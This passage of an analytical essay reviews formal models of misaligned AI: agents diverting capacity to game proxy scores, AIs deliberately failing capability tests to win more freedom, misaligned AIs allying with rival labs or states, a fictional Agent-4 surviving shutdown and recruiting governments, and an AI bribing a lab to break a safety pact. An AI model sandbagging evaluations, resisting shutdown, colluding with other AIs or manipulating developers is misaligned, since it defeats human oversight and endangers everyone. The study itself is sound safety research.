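Two equilibria are possible only if the danger rises steeply enough with diversion and a disaster destroys enough income. The feedback also disappears if a disaster would reduce the AI's score and its owner's profits by the same proportion.

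### Too much AI, and possibly too much checking

Pinter then lets owners decide how much AI capacity to install. Each owner knows its AI will divert some capacity, but treats wages and the risk of disaster as beyond the owner's control. When all firms install more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so AI agents divert more. This makes a disaster more likely, which further weakens the reward for useful work. In the example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with about 0.86.

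Nobody in this economy is racing for a prize. Gan's labs would also take too much risk without a contest, because each ignores the harm it does to the others. Pinter adds a harm that works through the AI's own incentives. The part of this harm that comes from wages disappears if owners hire their workers before the AI divides up its capacity, but the parts that come from shared risk remain.

Owners can also pay to check the AI's work, for example with hidden tests that make success harder to fake. This verification lowers the proxy weight. Firms may do too little of it, as teams do with safety in the race models, because one firm's checking makes every firm safer. They may also do too much, because when all firms check more, useful production grows, wages rise, and useful work pays less than each owner expected. If there were no shared risk of disaster, only the second effect would apply,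 and firms would do slightly too much checking. A shared risk adds the first effect, and either can be larger.

The result is clearer when firms move money from capacity to checking. In Pinter's numerical example, firms install about 1.2 units of capacity and their AI diverts 37% of it. Lowering the proxy weight by 1% costs a firm as much as 0.0054 units of capacity. If every firm makes that exchange, useful work stays the same and diverted capacity falls by the full amount of the reduction. The risk of disaster then falls, which encourages a little more useful work. A small shift from capacity to safety therefore makes people better off, whereas a rule that makes firms spend more on safety while their AI capacity stays the same could leave people worse off.

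### When more AI means less diversion

The case for less capacity can reverse when the economy has more than one industry. Suppose people want software and devices together, and device makers install more AI. Devices become plentiful, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software companies' AI then gains more from useful work and diverts less.

In Pinter's example, AI diverts 61% of its capacity in the software industry and 0.25% in the device industry. An extra unit of capacity raises total diversion by 0.63 units in software but lowers it by 0.02 in devices, and people would be better off if device makers installed slightly more capacity than they do. Pinter repeated the calculation with 27 combinations of proxy weights. A small expansion of the device industry made people better off in 25, although it reduced total diversion in only 14.

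A charge on AI capacity in the software industry would therefore help, but a charge on devices would do harm. An equal charge on both helped in all 27 cases. Whether the charge on devices does harm depends on how easily buyers can replace one product with the other. In this example, the harm disappears once the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers switch when relative prices change, reaches 3.5. A regulator would need to know a lot about each industry to set separate charges, so the equal charge looks safer.

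### Numbers from AI models

The values in the examples so far are illustrative, and Pinter did not estimate the model from data on real firms. To get a sense of realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year. Each gave three sets of answers, estimating how strongly an AI agent values its score, how likely a disaster would be if AI diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income people would keep afterwards. Pinter chose the model's remaining values and held them fixed.

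Each of the twelve sets of central answers gives a single equilibrium, in which AI diverts between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and the probability of disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The shared risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, each with a single equilibrium, but in two of them the probability of disaster is about 68% and 83%. Pinter could produce three equilibria by combining values from within one model's ranges, though no model proposed that combination.

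These answers are guesses by AI systems of the same kind as those whose alignment is in question. The low level of diversion is also largely assumed, because most of the answers directly specified how much capacity AI would divert if there were no shared risk. The survey is more useful for showing which values the conclusions depend on than for estimating the danger.

### One controller for many firms

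So far each AI has been too small to affect wages or the risk of disaster. Pinter also considers a controller that directs the AI at many firms, as might happen if they all relied on one outside provider. The controller accounts for two effects that a single firm's AI ignores. Diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which makes diversion cheaper, but it also puts the profits of all its firms at risk, which makes diversion more costly.

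If the controller serves a share *α* of all firms, it multiplies the profit side of the earlier condition by

1 − *ℓα* + *α*(1 − *ℓ*)*ηa*/*γ*

where *ℓ* is labour's share of income, *a* is useful capacity, *γ* measures how strongly output responds to useful AI, and *η* is the proportional fall in *m*(*X*) from one more unit of diversion. A result above 1 means that the controller diverts less than independent agents would.

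The effect of putting several firms under one AI controller depends heavily on the size of the danger. In the main example, where a disaster destroys almost everything, a single controller of all firms would divert nothing. The high-diversion equilibrium would also disappear, because the controller would not have to guess what other AI agents would do. With the values from Claude's first set of answers, where the danger is small, independent agents divert 2% of capacity. The same formula gives about 10% for four controllers that each have a quarter of the firms, and about 45% for a single controller of all firms.

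This complicates the common worry about many copies of one AI acting together. Coordination makes these agents more careful about a disaster that would hurt them, but also more willing to take advantage of workers. Competition between AI providers might also restrain diversion, but Pinter leaves that to future research.

### Hiring an AI without knowing what it is

Classic principal-agent models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI systems. Pinter also assumes that the owner knows exactly what the AI wants, although the owner cannot control how the AI uses the capacity.

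*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops that assumption. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that would produce a desired outcome. Here, the designer doesn't know the AI's preferences, what it can do or what it can find out. The designer commits in advance to rewards and permissions that depend on what the AI reveals about itself, for example through its test scores.

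An AI can hide an ability, for example by failing a hacking test on purpose, but it cannot fake one it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, because of this asymmetry, a designer can consider only schemes under which the AI does best by being honest about itself and then doing as it is told. One of these schemes can achieve whatever any other scheme could. The scheme has to deter the AI from combining dishonesty with disobedience, such as by pretending to be weak and then using its hidden ability.

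They also work out which behaviour a designer can get. Suppose the designer has decided how each type of AI should act, and that type 1 would pose as type 2, type 2 as type 3, and type 3 as type 1. A bonus for one type makes it less tempting for that type to pose as another, but more tempting for others to pose as it. These changes cancel out around the loop, so if the types would gain in total from posing, no set of bonuses can stop them all. A weak AI cannot pose as a strong one, which breaks many of these loops and lets the designer get a wider range of behaviour.

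The same reasoning shows when it is worth testing an AI before deciding what to let it do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stronger systems are more biased, so a company wants to give a weak system a spending limit of $10,000 and a strong one a limit of $5,000. The strong system would deliberately fail the test to get the higher limit. In a simplified version of the theory, Bergemann and colleagues find that the company then does just as well by setting one limit for every system without testing. If stronger systems are less biased, the company wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their strength. By testing, the company then does as well as if it already knew what each system was like.

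Many AI companies make deployment depend on the results of such tests. The value of this practice depends partly on whether alignment improves or worsens as systems become more capable. The tests may not reveal which is happening if a capable system has reason to underperform on them.

Bergemann and colleagues also separate an AI's average bias from the designer's uncertainty about it, and use "interpretability" to mean how small that uncertainty is. In the simplified model, where bias is measured on the same scale as the AI's actions, an AI with a known bias of 0.25 gets the same limit as one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. Lower average bias can therefore make up for greater uncertainty when the designer sets the limit, and vice versa. But progress on one also makes progress on the other more valuable, because a better-aligned AI gets more freedom and there is then more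 to gain from understanding it well.

### Diversion without takeover

The employee view fits everyday misbehaviour, such as faked test results and wasted computing power, better than it fits a takeover attempt. In Pinter's model, AI agents gain a score from diversion but no power. People own the firms, hire the workers and receive all the income that survives, and they remain in charge even after a disaster. In a version with many periods, people who lose 20% of their income install less AI, and the probability of another disaster falls from 4.9% to 3% in the next period.

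The agents also gain nothing from the disaster, a side effect that each is too small to influence. Because the main model covers a single period, an agent has no future to protect. Replacing AI systems more quickly, which was enough to trigger a takeover attempt in the first section's example, would therefore have no effect here.

Letting the AI spend its diverted capacity on escaping control would not represent a takeover attempt well, because the score rises fastest with the first unit of diversion. An AI preparing to escape might gain almost nothing until it had enough resources to succeed, and then a great deal at once. It might therefore do only useful work while its chances were poor, and a firm that measured diversion would see nothing wrong.

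The view may also assume too much about present systems. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) studies personal AI agents that might recommend more expensive products to users they infer are wealthy, without assuming that the agents have intentions or even consistent preferences. Such an AI can serve its user badly without responding to any of the incentives these models rely on.

Bergemann and colleagues represent a forbidden action as one with an infinitely negative reward, which no AI would choose. This is reasonable if the company can block the action. But if a very capable AI might get around the block, the penalty is no longer infinite, and the AI has to weigh its chance of success against what it would lose by failing.

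## The AI as a third player among rivals

An AI that wants to escape control might get help from one of two competing developers or states by offering to help it against the other. In the race models, rivalry is dangerous because it leads developers to cut precautions. If the AI is a third player, rivalry could be dangerous even between developers who take every precaution, because a developer with a rival might accept help from an AI it would otherwise never trust.

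Rivalry can change two terms in the takeover inequality. An ally with computers and an army would raise *q*, the AI's chance of success, and so make a takeover more likely. Competition for the AI's services would raise *O*, what it can expect if it doesn't attempt a takeover, and so make an attempt less attractive. The AI gains in both cases. Salib and Goldstein's games leave out both effects because they treat humanity as one player.

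### The third party who profits

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the classic account of this position in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902). He calls it *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices". Sometimes the third party gains without acting, because two rivals hold each other in check and leave it something that one of them would otherwise have fought for. Sometimes one rival helps it just to hurt the other. Simmel thought that English laws protecting workers began partly in the Tories' spite towards Liberal manufacturers. He is most interested in cases where both rivals want the third party's support, so it can set conditions.

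A weak third party can decide the outcome between two rivals if they are evenly matched. Simmel's example is the small party that holds the balance in a parliament. If the rivals have strengths of 50 and 48, a third party with a strength of 3 can decide which one wins, but it would need more than 20 if their strengths were 60 and 40. An AI's help would therefore be worth most in a close race. Armstrong and colleagues found that close races are also where developers who can see each other's capabilities take the fewest precautions.

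The third party does need some freedom to act. In an earlier essay, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, Simmel writes that a subordinate with two quarrelling superiors will often be crushed between them if he has no freedom, but can profit from the quarrel if he has any power of his own. An AI that its developers fully control is like the subordinate with no freedom.

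Simmel also points out that a common enemy can unite rivals. For the two developers, the AI could be an ally worth competing for or an enemy worth uniting against, and Simmel gives no general rule for telling which.

### Who allies with whom

The sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed such a rule in the 1950s, based on the relative strength of the three parties. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) sets out its four assumptions. A stronger party can control a weaker one and will try to. Each party wants to control as many of the others as it can. The strength of an alliance is the sum of its members' strengths. Finally, the three parties already deal with each other before any alliance forms, and if a strong party tries to force a weak one into a bad alliance, the others will combine against the strong party.

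Shenoy turns this into a calculation. An alliance wins if it has more than half the total strength. Its members then control whoever is outside it, and the stronger partner also controls the weaker one. A party's power is its share of all these relationships of control.

Suppose two labs each have a strength of 2 and an AI has a strength of 1. If the labs unite, each controls only the AI, so each has half the power. If one lab allies with the AI instead, that lab controls the other lab and the AI. The AI controls only the other lab, so the lab in the alliance has two thirds of the power and the AI has one third. Each lab therefore prefers the AI to the other lab as a partner.

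Now raise the AI's strength to 3. A lab that allied with it would be the weaker partner and have only a third of the power, so the labs do better to unite. At a strength of 5, the AI outweighs both labs together and needs nobody. Caplow's predictions for two equal labs are:

| Strength of the AI | Predicted alliance |
|---|---|
| **Less than either lab** | The AI and one lab |
| **Equal to each lab** | Any two of the three |
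| **More than either lab, less than both together** | The two labs |
| **Equal to both labs together** | The AI and one lab |
| **More than both labs together** | None |

The third row is the only one in which Caplow predicts with confidence that the labs will unite. It covers the period from when the AI overtakes a single lab until its strength has doubled. If its strength doubled every six months, the labs would have six months to form an alliance and use it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to seem weaker than it was. Some of the systems in Bergemann and colleagues' theory seem weaker than they are for other reasons.

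When all three strengths differ and the strongest party is weaker than the other two together, the weakest party belongs to every alliance that Caplow predicts. Suppose the leading lab has a strength of 4, the AI 3 and the lagging lab 2. The lagging lab can join either the leader or the AI. The AI has no reason to join the leader, because the leader would control it. A leader worried about the AI would have to offer the lagging lab good terms. If the leader had a strength of 6, it would be stronger than the other two together and no alliance would form.

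Caplow's theory is a useful first guess, but it fits labs and AI systems imperfectly. A lab may care more about profit or survival than about control. Strengths may not simply add together, since an AI's skill and a lab's computers could be of little use separately but very useful together. Much of a lab's strength may also come from the AI itself, in which case switching it off would weaken the lab. Finally, the theory takes strength as fixed, but an AI that a lab chose as its junior partner might become the stronger partner within a year.

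### When groups under threat fail to unite

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, study the failure to unite in more detail. In their model, a "pro-human movement" wants AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and an "AI replacement movement" wants no such restriction. The pro-human side has *m* parts and the replacement side has *n*. They fight one battle at a time, and each battle moves the front line one step. The pro-human side wins overall if the line moves *n* steps forward, and loses if it moves *m* steps back.

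Let *s* be the total strength of the replacement side, with the pro-human side's total set at 1. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and a part's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its strength. The pro-human side therefore wins a battle with probability 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* = *sm*/*n*. Its chance of winning overall is

*Q* = (1 − *x*<sup>*m*</sup>)/(1 − *x*<sup>*m*+*n*</sup>)

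or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *x* is exactly 1.

If the replacement side is united and twice as strong as the pro-human side, the pro-human side wins 33% of the time when united, 24% when split in two, and 17% when split in three. The replacement side wins correspondingly more often, which is why a threat benefits when its opponents are divided.

The pro-human side sometimes does better divided. If the opponent has a quarter of its strength, a movement split in two wins 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a united one. The divided movement does better because it can lose a battle and recover, instead of staking everything on one. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best choice against a sufficiently strong opponent.

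They then let the groups within the movement decide. Each votes for greater unity or for the status quo, and any group can veto unity. Unity costs each group *c* at the start. Victory gives each group a benefit *b* in every later period, which it discounts at rate *r*. A group votes for unity if

(*Q*<sub>united</sub> − *Q*<sub>divided</sub>) × *b*/(*e*<sup>*r*</sup> − 1) > *c*

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The next table shows how much a group would pay if victory was worth 1 a year to it and it discounted the future at 5% a year. The opponent is again united.

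| Strength the group thinks the opponent has | Chance of winning if united | Chance if split in two | Most it would pay for unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| **2** | 33% | 24% | 1.86 |
| **20** | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0.44 |

Park and Tegmark call the mistake in the top row complacency and the one in the bottom row defeatism. If the opponent's true strength is 2, a group that believes it is either of the other values will sacrifice too little for unity. They name three other causes of division. A myopic group cares too little about the future. At a discount rate of 20%, the figure in the middle row falls from 1.86 to 0.43. A naive group underestimates what it would lose if the other side won. A collaborationist group expects to gain from the other side's victory, so it vetoes unity even if unity requires no sacrifice.

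Park and Tegmark's evidence consists of chosen examples. The packaging industry and its associates created Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group. Park and Tegmark argue that its campaigns divided environmentalists who wanted to pick up litter from those who wanted less packaging. They also collect statements by AI industry leaders that could encourage each of the five weaknesses, but acknowledge that these do not prove that the leaders intended to divide their opponents. The examples make the mechanism believable but do not show how often it works.

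The groups in this model are people already losing work to AI and people who may lose it later, not competing labs. The opponent is a human movement whose strength is a fixed number. The movement benefits when the groups split, but it has no move that could cause a split.

Labs would probably find it harder to unite than these groups do. The groups unite only by unanimous vote, so none can enjoy the benefits of unity without contributing. A lab, however, could stay out of an agreement, benefit from its rivals' caution and take the lead. A lab might also become collaborationist if it thought an AI's help would win it the race, and it would be right to do so if the AI kept its side of the bargain.

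### An offer to those who fear being left behind

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a fictional story in which an AI uses rivalry between states this way. The story is a reasoned illustration and provides no evidence that such events are likely.

In the story, three American companies are about a month apart in the race, and a Chinese company is about six months behind. The leading company's AI, Agent-4, has long-term goals that conflict with its developers' goals. The American government has it tested and orders the company to shut it down, but copies survive abroad.

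Agent-4 then contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States will soon be powerful enough to dominate them permanently, and offers technological and military help to keep up. It admits that they have reason to distrust it, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. The American government threatens sanctions against any country that accepts, and offers governments that open their data centres to inspection a share of 15% of America's AI computing power. Many governments take the American offer. More than a dozen, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4.

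The United States and China can do without Agent-4 because they have other advanced AI systems. The countries that accept Agent-4's offer have no comparable system and fear falling behind. Agent-4 has been shut down in both leading countries, so it has little to lose by making the offer. If the countries that accept had trusted the United States to share the benefits of AI, Agent-4 would have had much less to offer them.

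The idea predates the story, since Lukas Gloor suggested in 2016 that an AI might approach foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence, but warn that it might start if talk of a race takes hold. On that view, exaggerated talk of a race could create the division between rivals that a misaligned AI would need.

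The story ends in a bargain. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, and expect it to fall as the American AI improves. They offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe, and the American side accepts. The new alliances have therefore improved both the two AI systems' chance of a takeover and what they can get without one.

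Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. He takes the story seriously partly because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. Those exercises are weak evidence, since real governments and AI systems may act differently from the people playing them. The story's author also thinks the final agreement could plausibly collapse, and had it hold largely because that version was easier to work out.

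### Would misaligned AI systems stick together?

Agent-4 and Deep-2 have different goals and cooperate only because neither could defeat the United States alone. Each would betray the other once it could win by itself, but neither ever gains that ability. Some people hope that misaligned AI systems would be worse at cooperating than this, so that developers could use them to supervise one another.

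An online essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues against that hope. It first describes two older objections. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choice and cooperate without talking. They might also be able to read each other's code and jointly build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. The essay describes both objections as plausible but argues that a simpler one is enough.

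In one analogy, two hostile colonial powers want a tribe's land, and the tribe offers to help one against the other. The offer is reasonable, and that power considers it, but it meets its enemy many times between its meetings with the tribe. The two powers work out what the tribe is doing, make each other offers that the tribe cannot match, and end up dividing the land. They can do this because they understand each other better and negotiate faster, even though they feel no loyalty to each other. The essay predicts the same of AI systems that can communicate with each other much more easily than with people.

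Caplow's theory would instead predict that one of two equally strong AI systems would ally with people, if people were weaker than either system but could still tip the balance. People would be the junior partner, with a third of the power. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on communication mattering more than relative strength. That seems likely for the systems it discusses, which have outgrown human oversight. It is less clear for earlier systems, because developers can still decide which ones run and whether they can talk to each other.

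A reader's reply to the essay suggests that AI systems will differ in how misaligned they are. Those that partly share human goals might side with humanity, and the rest might form an opposing alliance out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. Humanity would then have capable allies but would still have to identify them correctly.

Simmel saw both possibilities in ordinary households. He wrote that a single servant tends to identify with the employer's interests, but two servants can turn to each other and form a party against the employer. Yet an employer may also find two subordinates easier to control than one, because their jealousy keeps each obedient.

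Even AI systems that want an alliance have to agree on how to share the gains. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes two systems that can make commitments people cannot, for example by proving to each other which program will make their decisions. One program demands everything if it can prove that the other side will give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if the other side refuses. Two systems running this program could settle on half each. If one had instead committed to taking 70%, they would fight, even though each knew exactly what the other would do.

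Such commitments could solve the problem Goldstein identified between humans and AI, that a growing power cannot promise to remain moderate. But they could also fail in a new way, if each side locks in a demand that the other will not meet. DiGiovanni does not assume that the systems will reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other before they commit. The model covers only two systems and leaves out their developers' choices, so we cannot use it to judge whether a rivalry between labs would make an alliance between their AI systems more likely. If both labs ran copies of the same system, the situation might be closer to Pinter's common controller, which has nobody to bargain with.

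A failed alliance could still harm people if it led to a war between AI systems. In the AI Futures Project's story, the aligned American AI accepts a poor bargain partly because a war would kill so many people.

### Rival AI systems that serve the user

People could also be the third party who profits. Simmel's fullest example is the buying public in a competitive market, where sellers try to anticipate what customers want. He adds that the relationship would reverse immediately if the sellers formed a coalition.

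*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when competition between misaligned AI systems would have this effect. In its model, a user must choose an action and can consult several systems that know things the user does not. Each system tries to influence the choice for its own ends. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the systems' goals comes close to the user's goals, even if no single system's goals do.

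One of the paper's examples is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug X is worth 6 to the doctor and drug Y is worth 5. Each system adds 4 to the value of its sponsor's drug.

| | Doctor | AI sponsored by the maker of X | AI sponsored by the maker of Y | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug X** | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| **Drug Y** | 5 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

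The average is the doctor's own valuation plus 2, so the two biases cancel out. Suppose the doctor is about to prescribe Y. Switching to X would gain the doctor 1 and therefore gain the systems 1 on average, so at least one system must gain. Here the first system gains 5, so it has a reason to provide the missing information.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. If a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to the best choice, competition also does so in every equilibrium. A user who makes some mistakes can still do nearly as well, under somewhat weaker assumptions about what an aligned system could teach. And a user who tests all the systems and then relies only on the best one does nearly as well in equilibrium, without any assumption about how information is distributed.

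They also tested whether the main condition is realistic. In one experiment, a language model with a carefully written prompt played the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. A hundred rewordings of the prompt produced a hundred imperfectly aligned systems, and the best weighted combination of them matched the "human" much better than any one system did. This is encouraging but not surprising, because all the rewordings aimed at the same target. Another test, which used real people's answers to opinion polls, is more informative. On a wide range of questions, a combination of language models came closer to people's opinions than any single model did.

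The condition fails when the systems share a bias. Suppose the doctor has a third option, handing control of the hospital's computers to the AI systems. This is worth nothing to the doctor and 10 to each system. No weighting of the two systems' values would rank this option below drug X, although the doctor ranks it last. Rendall and colleagues report a common argument that power and resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. If that is right, competition would correct the biases that differ between AI systems but not their shared interest in escaping control.

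The systems studied by Collina and colleagues cannot act on that interest, because they choose only how to converse and the user always makes the final decision. The result is a good reason to want many competing advisers, but it is much less reassuring about systems that can act for themselves.

### The missing model

Nobody appears to have published a formal model with both competing developers and an AI that makes its own choices. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, but neither includes an AI that makes choices. Saklakov's model includes one, but it faces a single human authority. Park and Tegmark split the human side into separate players, but the threat in their model makes no decisions. Collina and colleagues come close in one respect, because their competing players can be either AI companies or AI systems. But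 each company and its AI count as one player, so an AI cannot turn against its own developer or help a rival.

The claim that a misaligned AI would gain from rivalry between developers therefore rests on a general theory of three-party conflict, a fictional scenario, and models that each leave out one part of the three-way conflict. These sources make it plausible that rivalry could help such an AI, but they are not enough to establish how much it would help or whether developers who understood the danger would unite in time.

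Some of the extensions that Roussel and colleagues propose would help, such as adding players and letting the race continue after one state has built superintelligence. An AI could be one of the added players if the modeller gave it payoffs and a decision to make. In the simplest version, two labs would race, the AI would offer to help one of them, and that lab would accept or refuse.

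## One race between two labs, solved with each kind of model

An invented example with illustrative numbers can stand in for the missing model and show where the two approaches disagree. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which they split equally if neither has an advantage. Both run copies of the same AI, which has a 20% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned AI gets only one opportunity to attempt a takeover, so it can't wait for a better one. If an attempt succeeds, neither lab gets any of the prize.

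The labs can join a joint-response pact. Each member promises to warn the other at the first sign of an attempt, and both then immediately cut off the AI's computing power. Joining reduces a lab's payoff by 2.5 because of monitoring and interrupted work. The pact protects nobody unless both labs join, because an AI that has lost its computers at one lab can continue at the other. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 if both join and 0.5 otherwise. A lab that stays out while its rival joins can work a little faster, so it gets 52 of the prize and its rival gets 48.

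### The pact under a risk function

A modeller who uses a risk function multiplies the 20% chance of misalignment by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The probability of disaster is then 4% if both labs join and 10% otherwise.

If both labs join, each expects 96% of 50, minus the 2.5 for membership, or 45.5. If only one joins, the outsider expects 90% of 52, or 46.8, and the joiner expects 90% of 48, minus 2.5, or 40.7. If both stay out, each expects 90% of 50, or 45.

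This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by staying out of the pact whatever its rival does, but both get more if both join (45.5) than if both stay out (45). A lab gains 1.3 by staying out when its rival joins, so the pact would hold only if someone could impose a penalty larger than 1.3.

### A pact that deters the AI

When the misaligned AI is a player, it chooses whether to try to take control. It values control at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and its outside option at 30, so it makes an attempt only if its chance of success is above 30%. An attempt is worth 50 without the full pact and 20 with it, so the AI makes an attempt unless the full pact is in place.

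When both labs join the pact, the risk is therefore zero instead of 4%, and each lab gets 50 minus 2.5, or 47.5. The other three payoffs stay the same, because in those cases the AI attempts a takeover, which matches the assumption behind the risk function.

| A lab's payoff | Risk function | AI as a player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both join** | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| **It stays out, rival joins** | 46.8 | 46.8 |
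| **It joins, rival stays out** | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| **Both stay out** | 45 | 45 |

The change in one number turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A lab now loses 0.7 by leaving a pact that its rival has joined, so nobody has to impose a penalty. Under the risk function, each lab weighed a larger share of the prize against a six-point rise in the risk. Here, leaving raises the risk by ten points because it also changes the AI's decision.

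Both labs staying out remains an equilibrium, and it is hard to leave. A lab gains 0.7 by joining if its rival also joins and loses 4.3 if its rival doesn't, so it should join only if it is more than 86% sure that its rival will join.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) suggests that even this may be optimistic. It studies two-player, two-action games in which each player sees the payoffs with a slight error. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players end up at the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, each player then does whatever is best against a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. Here joining is worth 44.1 against such a rival and staying out is worth 45.9, so staying out is the risk-dominant choice.

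Suppose each lab has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the cost of membership. If the cost were above 3.2, staying out would be better whatever the rival did. A lab whose estimate is just below 3.2 worries that its rival's estimate is just above, and stays out. A lab with a slightly lower estimate foresees this and stays out too. The same reasoning continues down to a cost of 0.7, far below the actual 2.5, so both labs stay out. Labs that can talk to each other might still do better.

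The nearest precedent for changing a third party from a fixed hazard into a player comes from research on business alliances. *Controlling alliances through executing pressure*, by Khodarinova, Binner and colleagues, starts with two rival firms in a prisoner's dilemma and adds an outside attack on both. When the attack represents "Nature", such as a harsh market, strong and even pressure makes an alliance possible. In the paper's numerical example, this happens once the pressure on each firm reaches about 43% of its maximum.

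They then let the attacker choose how hard to hit each firm. If each firm's half of the market is worth 8, the attacker does best to hit both at full strength, even though this makes them form an alliance. If each half is worth 5, it does better to hit one firm at slightly under 60% strength and the other at slightly under 46%, which keeps them fighting each other. It gains almost 3.2 this way, compared with 2 from a full attack on an alliance. The attacker may therefore hold back to prevent an alliance that a full attack would cause.

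### Where the two models part

Suppose the labs start replacing their systems more quickly, as in the first section's example, and the AI's outside option falls from 30 to 15. An attempt against the full pact still succeeds 20% of the time and is still worth 20 to the AI, which is now more than it gets from doing nothing. The risk with both labs in the pact therefore rises from zero to 4%, each lab's payoff falls from 47.5 to 45.5, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The risk function's figure of 4% is correct only after the labs change their practice.

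If the pact required members to delete any system that aroused suspicion, it might lower the AI's outside option below 20 and destroy the deterrence the members were trying to secure.

| AI's outside option | What a misaligned AI does | Result for the labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 20** | Attempts a takeover in every case | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **20 to 50** | Attempts one unless both labs join | Assurance game |
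| **Above 50** | Never attempts one | No need for a pact |

The risk function gives the right payoffs in the top row because the AI's decision never varies. The decision never varies in the bottom row either, so a risk function can be exact there too, but only if the modeller sets the risk to zero. A modeller who kept the original 4% and 10% would correctly predict that both labs stay out of the pact, but would mistake this for a failure. Each lab gets 50 by staying out, compared with 47.5 if both joined a pact they didn't need.

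The top row also covers an AI that cannot fail, like the one in Saklakov's model. No joint response could deter such an AI if it valued control more than its outside option, so the labs would spend 2.5 each and be no safer.

The cost of membership matters as much as the AI's outside option. The comparison of the two models below sets the outside option back to 30.

| Cost of joining | Risk function | AI as a player |
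|---|---|---|
| **Below 1.2** | Assurance game | Assurance game |
| **1.2 to 3** | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| **3 to 3.2** | Pact not worth having | Assurance game |
| **3.2 to 5** | Pact not worth having | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Above 5** | Pact not worth having | Pact not worth having |

The example sets the cost of a pact at 2.5, which is in the range where the two kinds of model lead to different remedies. If a pact costs almost nothing, or far more than it could save, a government can ignore the difference between the models.

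The top row shows that a risk function can also produce an assurance game, as it did for Roussel and colleagues. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of a race to superintelligence already make it a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

The example assumes a very mild disaster, in which the labs lose only their share of the prize. Suppose each lab also loses a further *D*. Under the risk function, a lab that leaves the pact gains 1.3 and raises the risk of disaster by six percentage points, so it stays if 0.06*D* is more than 1.3. That requires a *D* above about 22, which is less than a quarter of the prize. Developers who expected a takeover to kill them would presumably put *D* well above that. Both models would then give an assurance game, and the argument over which game the labs are playing would matter much less.

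The two models would still differ in other ways. With *D* at 100, both labs would have reason to keep the pact even after the outside option fell to 15. But the fall would still raise the risk from zero to 4%, and only the model with the AI as a player would predict that increase.

### The price of one lab

A misaligned AI has a reason to break the pact. It gets its outside option of 30 while both labs belong, but it can make an attempt worth 50 if either leaves, so it would give up anything worth less than 20 to get one lab to leave. The AI in this game can cause the split, unlike the opponent in Park and Tegmark's model.

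Suppose the AI offers lab A research help that A can use only outside the pact, perhaps a faster training method that the pact's monitoring would rule out. Let *h* be the value of this help to A, which A keeps whatever happens later. Lab B is in the pact and doesn't know about the offer.

How large *h* must be for A to leave depends on what A learns from the offer. An aligned AI might make the same offer to help A compete. In that case, A learns nothing about the AI's goals from the offer and still thinks there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned. Leaving is worth 46.8 + *h* and staying is worth 47.5, so A leaves if *h* is above 0.7, which is less than 1% of the prize.

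If only a misaligned AI would make the offer, A can infer from the offer that the AI is misaligned. If A then leaves the pact, the AI will certainly make an attempt, which has a 50% chance of success. A's expected payoff is therefore half of 52, or 26, plus the value of the help. If A stays, the pact deters even an AI known to be misaligned, and A gets 47.5. A now does better by leaving only if the help is worth more than 21.5.

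In between, if A puts the chance of misalignment at *m* after hearing the offer, leaving is worth 52 − 26*m* + *h*. So A leaves if

*h* > 26*m* − 4.5

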